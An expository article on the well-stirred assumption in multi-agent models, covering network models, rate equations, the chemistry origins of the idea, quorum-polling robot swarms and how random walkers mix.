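# The well-stirred system assumption in multi-agent modelling

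## What the well-stirred assumption says

The well-stirred system assumption is that an agent's next partner is equally likely to be any other agent in the population, and that encounters are independent of one another. An agent is any member of the population that has a state and can change it after an encounter, such as a robot with an opinion, a person with or without influenza, or a molecule. Modellers of robot swarms, voters, learners or evolving populations usually want to know how the whole group will behave, for instance whether its members will come to agree or how fast news will travel among them. That depends on the rules each agent follows and the order in which agents meet. The order is usually too complicated to track, so the modeller replaces the real pattern of encounters with the simplest random one.

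The phrase "well-stirred" comes from chemistry, and Parker and Zhang brought it into swarm robotics in 2009. Much the same idea is called "well-mixed" in many fields, "complete mixing" in evolutionary game theory, "homogeneous mixing" in epidemiology and "uniform gossip" in computer science. Bioglio, Génois and colleagues (2016) point out in *Recalibrating disease parameters for increasing realism in modeling epidemics in closed settings* that even elaborate epidemic simulations with separate schools, workplaces and households use homogeneous mixing within each, mostly for lack of data on who meets whom there.

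### Two requirements in one

In *The Impact of Network Connectivity on Collective Learning*, Crosscombe and Lawry (2021) define a well-stirred system as one where each agent is equally likely to encounter any other and where, "therefore", each interaction is an independent event. These are two separate requirements, because the second does not follow from the first. The paper's simulations include cases where the well-stirred assumption misleads.

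The well-stirred assumption has two parts. The first is uniformity, which means that in a population of $N$ agents, each of the other agents has probability $1/(N-1)$ of being a given agent's next partner. The second is independence, so even a complete record of past encounters would not help predict the next one.

Uniformity and independence are separate conditions, and encounters can meet either one without the other. Suppose 100 agents are paired at random once and stay paired. Before the draw, every agent had a 1 in 99 chance of getting any given partner, so the draw was uniform, but after the first meeting every later one is predictable. Now suppose that partners are drawn afresh for every meeting, and one agent is chosen three times as often as any other. These encounters are independent but not uniform. Crosscombe and Lawry's inference from "equally likely" to independence is correct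 only if "equally likely" means equally likely given everything that has happened so far, which is the sense a well-stirred model needs.

People tend to forget the independence half of the assumption, but epidemiologists have tried to measure it. Edmunds, Kafatos and colleagues (2006), in *Mixing patterns and the spread of close-contact infectious diseases*, contrast models in which having met makes two people no more or less likely to meet again with models in which people have fairly stable partners. To see which is more realistic, they had students at the University of Warwick keep diaries of their contacts on three separate days, and analysed 28 of them, with 1,783 contacts in all. Physical contact without conversation showed no sign of repeating with the same people from day to day. For sexual contact, including kissing, half the students reported a partner on the first day, and the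 remaining days added only one new partner across the whole group. The same students therefore looked well stirred for one kind of contact and close to a fixed network for another. The evidence on casual contact is thin (61 contacts), but it seems safe to say that whether a population is well stirred depends on which encounters matter for the question being studied.

### Drawing links from a complete network

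The well-stirred assumption is equivalent to treating the agents as a complete network. Each agent is a point, and a link joins two points if those agents can interact. In a complete network every pair is linked, so $N$ agents have $N(N-1)/2$ links.

Now pick a meeting the well-stirred way. Choose one agent at random (chance $1/N$ each), then choose its partner at random from the rest (chance $1/(N-1)$ each). Agents A and B can come together in two ways, A first or B first, so the chance that the next meeting is between them is

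$$2 \times \frac{1}{N} \times \frac{1}{N-1} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}.$$

Every pair has the same probability of being chosen, which is one divided by the number of links. Picking an agent at random and then a partner at random is therefore equivalent to drawing one link at random from the complete network. Conversely, if the drawn link is one of A's, each of A's $N-1$ links was equally likely, so A's partner is uniformly random. Meetings are independent because each step uses a new draw. With 100 agents there are 4,950 links, and a given agent takes part in 2% of meetings.

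Computer scientists who study "population protocols", in which many simple agents compute by meeting in pairs, start from the well-stirred assumption and then allow other networks. *Counting in Population Protocols on Graphs* (Berenbrink, Elsässer and colleagues, 2026) uses a random scheduler that picks one link per step, each with the same chance and independently of earlier picks. *Near-Optimal Leader Election in Population Protocols on Graphs* (Alistarh, Rybicki and Voitovych, 2022) notes that the complete network "naturally corresponds to well-mixed systems", and that it is often too simple a model where space affects who interacts with whom.

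A complete network specifies which agents may interact, but not how many interact at once. In a well-stirred system, two agents meet at a time and the others stay unchanged. A system in which every agent hears all the others simultaneously has the same complete network but behaves quite differently. News reaches everyone in one step, and an agent can find the majority opinion by counting, whereas an agent in a well-stirred system learns only one other agent's opinion at each meeting.

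Real robots can broadcast their beliefs but still combine beliefs with only one partner at a time. In *The Benefits of Interaction Constraints in Distributed Autonomous Systems*, Crosscombe and Lawry (2023) simulate drones that broadcast their beliefs to any other communicating drone in range. Each receiver then picks one received belief at random and combines it with its own.

The same paper distinguishes two networks. The physical network links drones that are close enough to communicate, and it changes constantly as they move. The interaction network links pairs that the designer allows to interact, and here it stays fixed from the start of a run. Two drones can exchange beliefs only if both networks link them. By default, designers leave the interaction network complete, with every pair linked, so proximity alone determines which drones communicate. Calling such a swarm well stirred adds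 the strong claim that the drones' movement makes every pair equally likely to be within range.

### Ring lattices and reshuffled networks

Testing the assumption requires networks that differ from the complete network by a controlled amount. The most convenient family starts from the ring lattice, in which $N$ agents are arranged in a circle and each is linked to its $k$ nearest neighbours, half on either side. An agent's degree is its number of links, so every agent in the lattice has degree $k$. The lattice is a plain ring when $k=2$ and the complete network when $k=N-1$.

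A second setting, the rewiring probability $\rho$, adds disorder. Crosscombe and Lawry describe the procedure, which Watts and Strogatz introduced for their "small-world" networks. It goes clockwise round the circle, taking each agent's link to its nearest clockwise neighbour. With probability $\rho$, it moves the far end of that link to an agent chosen at random, unless this would duplicate an existing link. It then repeats this for the second-nearest neighbours, and so on until it has considered every original link. The lattice is unchanged at $\rho=0$, and the network is random at $\rho=1$. With 12 agents, $k=4$ and $\rho=0.2$, about five of the 24 links move.

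Raising $k$ to its maximum gives a well-stirred system, but raising $\rho$ to 1 does not, because each agent keeps the same partners forever, even though they come from all over the circle. If an agent has ten partners, the chance that its next partner is the same as its previous one is 1 in 10, however large the population.

What if the network changes instead? Take any network in which every agent has degree $k$, and before each meeting shuffle the agents over its positions at random. A given pair ends up with a link between them with chance $k/(N-1)$. The network has $Nk/2$ links, so the draw then lands on that particular link with chance $2/(Nk)$. Multiply the two:

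$$\frac{k}{N-1} \times \frac{2}{Nk} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}.$$

The number of neighbours each agent has cancels out, so a ring that is reshuffled before every meeting is exactly as well stirred as a complete network, even though each agent has only two neighbours at any instant. A snapshot showing few links is therefore not evidence against the assumption, because it doesn't show how long the links last.

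Physicists call a network of this kind "annealed" and a fixed one "quenched". Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) derive the same cancellation for agents trying to agree on one of two words in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. In their simulations with one pair of words, populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents never reached consensus on the complete network, but always did on a random network where every agent kept the same four neighbours. When the simulation reshuffled those neighbours before every interaction, no run reached consensus.

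The cancellation requires all agents to have the same degree, or number of links. If some agents have many more links than others, reshuffling makes the encounters independent, but well-connected agents still turn up more often as partners. The outcome then also depends on whether the model draws a link at random, which favours well-connected agents, or draws an agent first and then one of its neighbours. Passaro and colleagues note that the two rules are equivalent when all degrees are equal.

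### The rate equation

The main reward for assuming a well-stirred system is that one can forget who is who and keep only the share of agents in each state. The simplest case is the spread of a single piece of information. Say that $I$ of the $N$ agents have it, and that anyone who meets an informed agent becomes informed. Exactly $I(N-I)$ pairs contain one informed and one uninformed agent, out of $N(N-1)/2$ pairs altogether. The next meeting therefore informs somebody new with chance

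$$p_I = \frac{2I(N-I)}{N(N-1)}.$$

Uniformity lets the modeller count pairs, and independence lets the modeller rely on that count alone, without tracking which agents have already met.

Write $x=I/N$ for the informed share. Each success raises $x$ by $1/N$. Take as the unit of time $N/2$ meetings, so that each agent has one meeting per unit on average (a meeting occupies two agents). The expected rise in $x$, at the current rate, is then

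$$\frac{N}{2} \times \frac{1}{N} \times p_I = x(1-x)\,\frac{N}{N-1}$$

per unit of time. For large $N$ the last factor is practically 1 and the random ups and downs are small compared with the population, which leaves the rate equation

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x).$$

An equation like this is also called a mean-field model. A share $x$ of agents have the news, each has one meeting per unit of time, and a share $1-x$ of those meetings are with an agent who lacks it. The informed share grows almost exponentially at first and levels off once most meetings are between informed agents. Some authors count $N$ meetings as one unit of time, which puts a factor of 2 in front of the right-hand side but doesn't change the process.

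The rate equation does require a large $N$. If the share has mean $m$ and variance $v$ across many runs of the random process, the mean grows at a rate $m(1-m)-v$, apart from the factor $N/(N-1)$. The rate equation omits the $v$. The physicist Daniel Gillespie made the equivalent point about chemical reactions in *A General Method for Numerically Simulating the Stochastic Time Evolution* (1976), where he observed that deterministic equations treat the average of a product as the product of the averages. His rule of thumb was that hundreds or thousands of molecules are enough for most systems, but he warned that fluctuations can have dramatic effects near an instability even when the numbers are enormous.

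### One informed agent among a hundred

Take 100 agents, one of them informed. On the complete network, 99 of the 4,950 pairs include that agent, so each meeting has a 1 in 50 chance of passing the news on and the first success takes 50 meetings on average. Things then speed up. With 50 agents informed, 2,500 of the 4,950 pairs would spread the news, and a success comes about every second meeting. At the end it slows down again, and the last uninformed agent takes another 50 meetings to reach. Adding up all the waits gives

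$$\sum_{I=1}^{N-1} \frac{1}{p_I} = \frac{N-1}{2}\sum_{I=1}^{N-1}\left(\frac{1}{I}+\frac{1}{N-I}\right) = (N-1)\,H_{N-1},$$

where $H_{N-1}$ is the harmonic number $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac{1}{N-1}$. For 100 agents the total is about 513 meetings, or a little over ten per agent. Burman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Time-Optimal Self-Stabilizing Leader Election in Population Protocols*, give the same formula along with a bound on bad luck. For 100 agents, that bound puts the chance of needing more than twice the expected number of meetings at roughly 0.1% or less.

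The rate equation is reasonably accurate here. It puts the halfway point at 230 meetings, while the exact expectation is 255. Most of the gap comes from the very beginning, when the spread depends on when one particular agent happens to meet somebody. The equation also never reaches $x=1$, so it cannot be used to predict when the last agent finds out.

Now put the same 100 agents on a fixed ring with $k=2$. The informed agents always form an unbroken arc. In their proof for general networks, Alistarh and colleagues use the fact that the informed group grows only when the scheduler draws a link between an agent inside the group and one outside it. An arc has two ends, so there are always two such links out of 100. Each new agent takes 50 meetings on average, from the first to the last, and informing all 99 takes

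$$(N-1) \times \frac{N}{2} = 99 \times 50 = 4{,}950$$

meetings. (That this equals the number of links in the complete network has no deeper significance.) The ring is nearly ten times slower, and the gap widens quickly with size.

| Agents | Expected meetings, complete network | Expected meetings, ring | Per agent, complete network | Per agent, ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 45 | 5.1 | 9 |
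| 100 | 513 | 4,950 | 10.3 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 7,477 | 499,500 | 15.0 | 999 |
| 10,000 | 97,865 | 49,995,000 | 19.6 | 9,999 |

The rate equation goes wrong on the ring. When half the agents are informed, $x$ is one half on both networks, so the equation gives the same speed for both. But 51% of meetings would then spread the news on the complete network, compared with 2% on the ring, where nearly all the informed agents have informed neighbours on both sides. Repeat meetings are part of the problem. The chance that an agent's next partner is the same as its previous one is 1 in 99 on the complete network and 1 in 2 on the ring, and a repeat meeting on the ring passes on news only if one of the two agents has heard it from its other neighbour in the meantime.

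News spreads slowly around the ring because the ring has a large diameter, which is the greatest number of steps separating any two agents. For networks in which no agent has more than some fixed number of links, Alistarh and colleagues prove that the expected number of meetings grows in proportion to $N$ times the larger of $\log N$ and the diameter. A ring's diameter is about $N/2$, hence the $N^2$ growth. A typical random network with, say, four links per agent also has few links, but its diameter is only of order $\log N$, so news crosses it in order $N\log N$ meetings, as on the complete network. This random network is still not well stirred in the sense defined above, because its agents have fixed partners and meet them repeatedly. Agreement on the speed of news is therefore weak evidence that the assumption will serve for voting or cooperation.

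### Why chemists could assume it

In chemistry the assumption underlies the law of mass action, by which two substances react at a rate proportional to the product of their concentrations. The term $x(1-x)$ is mass action with informed and uninformed agents as the two substances. Gillespie asked what must be physically true for this law to hold. Over a very short time, a molecule moving relative to another sweeps out a small volume, and the two collide if the second molecule's centre lies inside it. The chance of a collision is the swept volume divided by the volume of the container, but only if the second molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the container. Every pair then has the same chance of colliding, so the modeller can count pairs, of which there are $X_1X_2$ for two kinds of molecule, or $X(X-1)/2$ for a reaction between molecules of one kind.

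If nobody is stirring the flask, the molecules' own motion must keep scattering them at random. Gillespie therefore required collisions that cause no reaction to be much more frequent than collisions that do, so that each molecule has time to bounce to a random place before it next reacts. Where reactive collisions are more frequent, he expected both the random and the deterministic versions of the theory to fail, and thought one would probably have to follow the positions of individual molecules.

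Gillespie, Petzold and Seitaridou (2014), in *Validity conditions for stochastic chemical kinetics in diffusion-limited systems*, restate the condition as a comparison of two times. One is the time a molecule needs to wander to a random position in the container, $\tau_d$. The other is the average time before it reacts, $\tau_r$. The system stays well mixed if

$$\tau_d \ll \tau_r.$$

For molecules drifting through a liquid, the assumption holds when the reacting molecules are sparse. When they are crowded, they react with whatever is nearby before they have travelled any distance. The paper also says that a well-mixed system need not contain many molecules. A flask of ten molecules can be perfectly mixed, even though a rate equation would describe it poorly. Nor does a large number guarantee mixing, since a ring of a million agents is not mixed at all.

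The same comparison of times applies to agents, which must mix quickly compared with how fast they change state. For networks, Boguñá, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2008), in *Langevin approach for the dynamics of the contact process*, state the condition as links reshuffling much faster than the process running on them, and note that mean-field predictions usually correspond to that limit. A robot that crosses its arena in a minute and updates its opinion once an hour will meet a fairly random partner at each update. If it updates every second, it will mostly meet the same few neighbours.

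Gillespie's original wording, about the frequency of non-reactive collisions, needs more care outside chemistry. On the ring of 100 agents, 98% of meetings are non-reactive, in that they pass on no news. These meetings don't mix the population, because agents keep their places on the ring, whereas molecules leave a collision in new directions.

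## Robots that poll the teammates they meet

Christopher Parker and Hong Zhang, roboticists at the University of Alberta, wanted groups of very simple robots to make joint decisions with no robot in charge. They had each robot poll the teammates it happened to meet and act once enough of them agreed. The poll's accuracy depends on how well those teammates represent the whole group, so Parker and Zhang needed to assume that the system was well stirred.

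Parker's doctoral thesis, *Collective Decision-Making in Decentralized Multiple-Robot Systems* (2009), cites an earlier conference paper for the term "well-stirred", so the term reached swarm robotics in 2008. That paper, *Consensus-based task sequencing in decentralized multiple-robot systems using local communication* (Parker and Zhang, 2008), is about getting a team to move from one subtask to the next together. Parker gives the example of painting a surface. If some robots start on the primer while others are still sanding, the dust ruins the primer, so no robot should move on until enough of its teammates agree that the sanding is finished.

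Parker's definition of the term lists uniformity and independence as two separate conditions.

### Recruiting for the best option

Parker and Zhang (2009), in *Cooperative Decision-Making in Decentralized Multiple-Robot Systems*, studied a harder decision, the best-of-N problem, in which a team must agree unanimously on whichever of several options scores highest on some measure. The robots' behaviour imitates that of honeybees and *Temnothorax* ants, whose colonies make a similar decision when they choose a new nest.

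Valentini, Ferrante and Dorigo (2017) later formally defined the problem in *The best-of-n problem in robot swarms*. Each option has a quality between 0 and 1, and a cost, the average time a robot needs to sample that quality once. A swarm of $N$ robots has decided once at least $(1-\delta)N$ of them favour the same option, where $\delta$ is a tolerance well below one half that the designer sets. Parker and Zhang wanted unanimity, or $\delta=0$.

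In their scheme no robot needs to compare the options. A robot that has found one recruits teammates to it, and does so more often the better it rates the option. Say that $N_A$ robots favour option A, $N_B$ favour option B and $N_o$ are still idle. Each supporter of A sends a recruiting message every $T_A$ seconds to a random teammate. In a well-stirred system that teammate is idle with probability $N_o/(N-1)$, so idle robots join A at the rate

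$$N_A \times \frac{1}{T_A} \times \frac{N_o}{N-1} = \beta_A N_A N_o, \qquad \beta_A = \frac{1}{(N-1)\,T_A}.$$

The same reasoning for B gives the rate equations that Parker writes down for the simplest version, in which a recruited robot never switches:

$$\frac{dN_A}{dt}=\beta_A N_A N_o, \qquad \frac{dN_B}{dt}=\beta_B N_B N_o, \qquad \frac{dN_o}{dt}=-\beta_A N_A N_o-\beta_B N_B N_o.$$

As with the spread of news, each product of two counts stands for a random meeting.

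Dividing the second equation by the first removes $N_o$, so one can find the final split without solving for time. If B's supporters recruit twice as often as A's, and each option starts with one supporter, then $N_B=N_A^2$ throughout. With 100 robots, recruitment ends with about 10 robots for A and 90 for B. But if ten robots already favour A when the first robot finds B, then $N_B=(N_A/10)^2$, and A, the worse option, finishes ahead by 62 robots to 38.

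Parker points out this weakness (options found early get a substantial head start) and prefers versions in which supporters of one option can be recruited to another. Once no idle robots remain, the simplest of these gives

$$\frac{dN_B}{dt}=(\beta_B-\beta_A)\,N_A N_B,$$

so the better option wins from any starting point. If the two are equally good, the right-hand side is zero and the team can stay split. Parker's fix is to make robots recruit faster the more popular their option already is, which turns any small lead into a growing one.

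All of this assumes a large population as well as a well-stirred one. According to the equation, a single supporter of B is enough. In practice, a supporter of A may recruit that robot first, and the team then loses B as an option. This happens because the team is small, not because it is poorly mixed. In trials with 11 real robots, only four of which searched for options at the start, Parker found that this loss accounted for 60% of the wrong decisions.

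### Taking the poll

Waiting for complete agreement could take a long time, so Parker and Zhang's robots stop recruiting at a quorum, which is the minimum share of support an option needs before the whole team adopts it. A robot that favours an option asks each teammate it meets whether that teammate favours it too. It keeps the $n$ most recent answers and commits when the share of "yes" answers reaches a threshold $Q$. From then on it tells every teammate it meets to commit to the same option, and they pass the instruction on, so one robot that commits by mistake can cause the whole team to commit.

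If $N_a$ of the $N$ robots favour the option, each of them has $N-1$ teammates, of whom $N_a-1$ agree with it. The quantity the robot is trying to estimate is

$$C_a=\frac{N_a-1}{N-1},$$

which Parker calls the apparent consensus. The robots cannot identify one another, so a robot has no way to skip a teammate it has already asked, or to give that teammate's second answer less weight. Human pollsters can draw names from a list. The robots have to rely on random encounters for this, and that is why the test needs a well-stirred system.

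The robot's estimate of agreement depends on encounters being both uniform and independent. If some teammates turn up more often than others and their opinions differ from the rest, the estimate is wrong on average. If encounters are uniform but not independent, the estimate is right on average but varies more than it would with independent encounters. For example, if the true agreement is 50%, 15 independent answers give an estimate with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. If the 15 answers instead come from five randomly chosen teammates who each answer three times, which the robot cannot detect, the standard deviation is 22 points, the same as for five independent answers.

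When the system is well stirred, each answer is "yes" with probability $C_a$ regardless of the others, so the number of "yes" answers follows the binomial distribution. A robot needs at least $nQ$ of them, rounded up. Parker therefore gives the chance that one robot's test comes out positive as

$$P=\sum_{i=\lceil nQ\rceil}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,C_a^{\,i}\,(1-C_a)^{n-i}.$$

All $N_a$ supporters run the test, and it takes only one positive result to start the commitment. If their tests are independent of one another, the chance of at least one is

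$$1-(1-P)^{N_a}.$$

(Readers who look up the thesis will find that the expanded version of this formula lacks a "1 −" inside the bracket. The values Parker plots fit the correct form.)

### Fifteen answers from five teammates

Parker suggests $n=15$ and $Q=80\%$ as a good way to test for a true quorum of 50%. Consider a team of 15 robots in which eight favour the option. Each of the eight has 14 teammates, seven of whom agree, so $C_a$ is exactly 50%. To commit, a robot needs 12 "yes" answers out of 15. With independent encounters the chance is

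$$P=\frac{455+105+15+1}{2^{15}}=\frac{576}{32{,}768}\approx 1.8\%,$$

and the chance that at least one of the eight commits is $1-(1-0.018)^8$, or about 13%.

Now suppose the robots mix poorly, and each one meets only five teammates, three times each. If nobody changes its opinion in the meantime, the number of "yes" answers must be a multiple of three, and 12 of them means that four of the five teammates agree. If the five opinions are treated as independent coin flips, the chance of four or five heads is $6/32$, or 18.8%. The test looked fairly safe before, but its chance of failing for the group is now $1-(1-0.188)^8$, or about 81%.

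Treating the polls as coin flips overstates the problem a little. In a team of 15, a robot polls five different teammates out of 14, of whom exactly seven agree, so a robot that has met several supporters has fewer left to meet. Accounting for this lowers the figures to 13.3% per robot and about 68% for the group.

| Where a robot's 15 answers come from | False positive, one robot | False positive, at least one of eight |
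|---|---|---|
| 15 independent encounters | 1.8% | 13% |
| Five teammates three times each, opinions as coin flips | 18.8% | 81% |
| Five teammates three times each, drawn from 14 of whom seven agree | 13.3% | 68% |
| All 14 teammates once, one of them twice | 0% | 0% |

The group figures for repeated teammates also depend on the assumption that the robots' tests are independent. Robots that keep meeting the same few teammates would probably have some of those teammates in common, so their errors would tend to coincide. This would somewhat lower the chance of at least one error.

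The last row of the table shows that a departure from independence can also help. A robot that met every teammate in turn would hear seven or eight "yes" answers and could never reach 12. Repeat meetings are a problem only when they are more common than chance would make them. Fifteen random encounters in a team of this size involve only about nine different teammates on average, and the binomial formula already allows for these repeats.

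The 13% applies only to a single test. Each robot repeats the test with every new answer, so the risk of at least one mistake grows the longer the true agreement stays near 50%. This risk grows much more slowly than the number of tests, because successive tests share 14 of their 15 answers.

### Spacing out the questions

Parker notes in the thesis that the assumption could fail in a densely populated system, where encounters may not be independent. Parker proposes that a robot count only every $i$-th encounter, or only encounters separated by a long enough time, so that the robots can mix between polls.

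Spacing out the questions is sensible and needs no extra hardware, but it takes time. In Parker's simulations the median gap between encounters was about 22 seconds. At that pace a robot collects 15 answers in roughly five and a half minutes, but it would need more than a quarter of an hour if it counted only every third encounter. Its teammates may change their answers in the meantime, so the oldest ones may be out of date. A larger $n$ already makes the estimate more accurate but slower, and spacing out the questions adds to the delay.

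The remedy also depends on the robots changing places between questions. A robot that keeps the same five neighbours gets the same five answers however long it waits. Parker gives no rule for choosing $i$ or the waiting time, and in the trials the robots counted every answer they received.

### Fifteen simulated robots

The trials measured how well the quorum test worked in practice. The main quantity is the observed quorum, meaning the share of robots that really agree at the moment the first robot commits. To predict it, Parker finds the value of $C_a$ at which the chance of at least one positive test reaches 50%, and then converts it to a share of the whole team, counting the robot itself:

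$$\frac{(N-1)\,C_a+1}{N}.$$

With 50 robots and $n=15$, the predicted observed quorum is only 53% for a threshold $Q$ of 80%, and 10% for a threshold of 20%. Both fall below the threshold because some robot nearly always gets a run of lucky answers before the true agreement reaches $Q$. For 15 robots, the same calculation at $Q=80\%$ gives about 61%.

The simulation had 15 round robots, each half a metre wide, in a circular arena 12 metres across. They drove in straight lines and turned to a random heading whenever they met a wall or a teammate. Two robots could talk only if their hulls were within 10 centimetres of each other, so 95% of messages reached exactly one teammate. The team's task was to decide together that a building site was large enough. Once a robot had driven 11 metres without meeting an obstacle, it concluded that the site was large enough and began polling. There was no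 recruitment, so opinions changed only when a robot made a long enough run itself or when a committed robot told others to commit.

The robots moved in the same way whatever they had concluded, so Parker could record 40 runs of about 42 minutes each and replay the logged encounters with different settings. The tests covered five values of $n$ from 5 to 25 and four thresholds from 20% to 80%. The observed quorum rose with both $Q$ and $n$, much as predicted. A second method, in which a simple circuit tracks the share of "yes" answers with two decaying voltages, performed almost identically.

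The one clear discrepancy was at $Q = 0$, where all values of $n$ should in theory give the same observed quorum, but the lines through the simulated results did not meet. Parker attributes this to the time it takes to gather votes, which the prediction leaves out. While a robot waits for its $n$ answers, more teammates finish a long run and come to agree, so the real agreement has grown by the time the robot can commit.

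Poor mixing probably didn't cause the gap, because it would have lowered the observed quorum. If every robot met five teammates three times each, false positives would come earlier, and the predicted observed quorum at $n=15$ and $Q=80\%$ would fall from about 61% to about 46%. The delay in Parker's explanation would raise the observed quorum, as the results require, but it could also hide a moderate amount of repetition that lowers it, and Parker plots the results without giving figures for the fit. The simulations are therefore decent evidence that the quorum test works in this arena, but only indirect evidence that the encounters were independent. The robots also covered less than 3% of the floor, far from the dense conditions that the caveat is about.

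The simulated robots were good at passing on the final instruction to commit. A committed robot stopped after a set time without finding an uncommitted one, and when that time was 180 seconds or more, the whole team committed in every run. But reaching every teammate is easier than sampling teammates independently, as the comparison of news on random and complete networks showed.

### Real robots with random addresses

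The physical trials used 11 robots in a hexagonal arena with sides of 2.75 metres. Their radios reached across the whole arena, so distance didn't limit which robots could communicate. Parker therefore simulated local communication. Whenever a robot bumped into a teammate or a wall, it sent its question to a teammate picked at random from a list of network addresses.

Parker and Zhang had developed this kind of messaging for its own sake. In a 2006 paper, they called it random peer-to-peer communication and showed that a team can use it to share information in a time that grows only with the logarithm of the team's size. Parker and Zhang (2007) then ran it on up to ten real robots with ordinary wireless equipment, at up to 50 messages a second. It is a good way to get a well-stirred system, because a random number generator picks each robot's partners from the whole team. For the same reason,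 the physical trials can't show whether robots mix well by moving around.

They do test the rest of the theory. With $n$ set to 5 or 15, the observed quorum again rose with the threshold and was again higher than predicted, particularly at low thresholds. The gap was larger than in the simulations. Parker gives the same explanation as before, which is more convincing here because mixing cannot be the cause. The real robots reached their individual conclusions faster (the first after 31 seconds on average, compared with 123 in simulation), so agreement had more time to grow while votes came in.

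The best-of-N trials used the same robots and random addressing. Two lamps of different brightness marked two candidate sites, and the robots had to choose the brighter one using noisy light sensors. Parker and Zhang report that the team made the best choice at least 80% of the time and was unanimous every time. In Parker's fuller account, accuracy was at least 80% when the quorum threshold was 50% or more. At a threshold of 33%, with all 11 robots searching at the start, eight of 20 decisions were wrong, because enough robots sometimes found the same site by chance to meet the quorum before any robot had recruited another.

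The observed quorum was even higher in these trials, which Parker attributes to recruitment. Support for the leading site grows while its supporters are polling, so the answers they collected earlier understate its current support. Supporters of the weaker site tend to switch sites, and have to restart their polls, before they have collected enough answers to commit to it by mistake.

Parker also simulated best-of-N decisions with robots that travelled to the sites. These robots counted how many others they could see at their favoured site instead of polling the teammates they met. Polling would have been risky because supporters of a candidate site keep going back to it, whereas in the building-site task a robot's movements had nothing to do with its opinion. A robot that polled at its favoured site would mostly meet teammates who agreed with it. Spacing out the encounters could make the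 answers more independent, but it would not remove this bias.

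## How well random movement mixes a population

Parker's simulated robots relied on wandering to meet new teammates to poll. Wandering mixes them imperfectly, because two robots that have just met are still close together and may soon meet again. How close a wandering population comes to being well stirred depends largely on how quickly the chance of a repeat meeting falls.

The most detailed answer comes from work on ants. Several ant species judge how crowded a place is by how often they bump into other ants, and *Temnothorax* scouts use this to tell when enough scouts have gathered at a new nest. *Ant-Inspired Density Estimation via Random Walks* (Musco, Su and Lynch, 2016) works out how accurate such an estimate can be if the ants walk at random.

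The walkers move on a square grid of $A$ sites whose opposite edges join, so there are no walls. Each walker starts on a random site. In every round it steps to one of the four neighbouring sites at random and counts the other walkers there. After $t$ rounds it divides its total count by $t$ to estimate the density $d=n/A$, where $n$ is the number of other walkers on the grid.

The answer is exactly right on average. In any round, every other walker is equally likely to be on any site, so each has a 1 in $A$ chance of sharing the counting walker's site, and these $n$ chances add up to $d$. However, the counts aren't independent, because a walker, like Parker's robots, can't recognise one it has already met and counts it again every time they meet.

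### Meeting the same walker again

The chance of a repeat meeting is easiest to find on a ring. Suppose two walkers meet and then each takes $m$ steps, left or right at random. If the ring is too long for them to go all the way round, they are together again only if both have taken the same number of steps to the right. The chance of that is

$$\binom{2m}{m}\frac{1}{4^m}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi m}}.$$

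Each step on the grid moves a walker one unit forwards or backwards along each of the two diagonals, and the two directions are independent coin flips. The walkers meet only if their positions match on both diagonals, so the chance is the square of the chance on the ring, or about $1/(\pi m)$. If the walkers instead move to a random site at every step, their earlier meeting makes no difference and the chance is $1/A$ for any $m$.

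Musco and colleagues prove bounds of the same form, $1/(m+1)$ for the grid and $1/\sqrt{m+1}$ for the ring, each up to a constant factor. Both bounds also include an added $1/A$ term for walkers that go all the way round.

The expected number of repeats within $t$ steps is the sum of these chances. The sum of $1/m$ grows like $\log t$, and the sum of $1/\sqrt m$ grows like $\sqrt t$. The table gives the values for a million sites.

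| Steps since the meeting | Chance of meeting at that step, ring | Same, grid | Expected repeats so far, ring | Same, grid | Same, moves to random sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.000001 |
| 10 | 18% | 3.1% | 2.7 | 0.8 | 0.00001 |
| 100 | 5.6% | 0.32% | 10 | 1.5 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 35 | 2.3 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | 0.003% | 112 | 3.0 | 0.01 |

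Random walkers on a grid are clearly not well stirred, since a pair that has just met is hundreds of thousands of times more likely to meet on the next step than a random pair. But they drift apart quickly enough that the repeats hardly accumulate. (Parker's remedy of spacing out the questions should therefore work better on an open floor than in a corridor. Waiting ten times as long cuts the chance of a repeat tenfold on the grid, but only about threefold on the ring.)

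### What the repeats cost

The main theorem of Musco and colleagues covers runs of up to $A$ rounds. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a walker's estimate is within a fraction $\epsilon$ of the true density, where

$$\epsilon\le c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{td}}\;\log(2t)$$

and $c$ is a constant. The product $td$ is the expected number of meetings, so the square root is the usual error from counting that many independent events. Walkers that jump to a random site each round would have only this error. The price of walking is the factor $\log(2t)$, which comes from the sum of the repeat chances. Put in terms of time, the jumping walkers need about $\log(1/\delta)/(d\epsilon^2)$ rounds, and the theorem multiplies this by the square of $\log\log(1/\delta)+\log(1/d\epsilon)$ for walkers on the grid.

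With 100,000 other walkers on a million sites, $d=0.1$, and each walker has 1,000 meetings on average over 10,000 rounds. Repeat meetings multiply the variance of its count by one plus twice the average number of repeats that follow a meeting. The standard deviation of its density estimate is 3.2% of the true density for jumping walkers, 8% on the grid and 39% on the ring. To reach 3.2%, walkers on the grid would need nearly eight times as many rounds. Walkers on the ring would need over 200 million rounds, because the time needed there grows with the square of $1/(d\epsilon^2)$.

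In three dimensions, repeat meetings hardly matter. The chance of another meeting after $m$ steps falls like $1/m^{3/2}$, and the expected number of repeats on a cubic grid levels off at about a half. Musco and colleagues show that density estimation in three or more dimensions is as accurate as with jumping walkers, up to a constant factor, although a walker still takes a very long time to reach a random part of the grid. Density estimation depends on "local mixing", meaning that walkers spread out over their neighbourhood instead of revisiting the same sites. This is a weaker condition than the full mixing between reactions that chemists assume.

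Real robots usually drive straight for a while before they turn, which separates them faster. For robots with speed $v$ and communication range $r$ in an arena of area $\mathcal{A}$, *A Kinetic Theory of Encounter-Based Information Propagation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) derives a meeting rate for each pair of

$$\frac{4v}{\pi}\times 2r\times\frac{1}{\mathcal{A}}=\frac{8vr}{\pi \mathcal{A}}.$$

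Here $4v/\pi$ is the average relative speed of two robots with independent random headings, and $2r$ is the width of the strip that one robot sweeps out relative to the other. The formula holds when the range is small compared with the arena. It adapts Gillespie's argument about colliding molecules to two dimensions and, like that argument, requires random positions.

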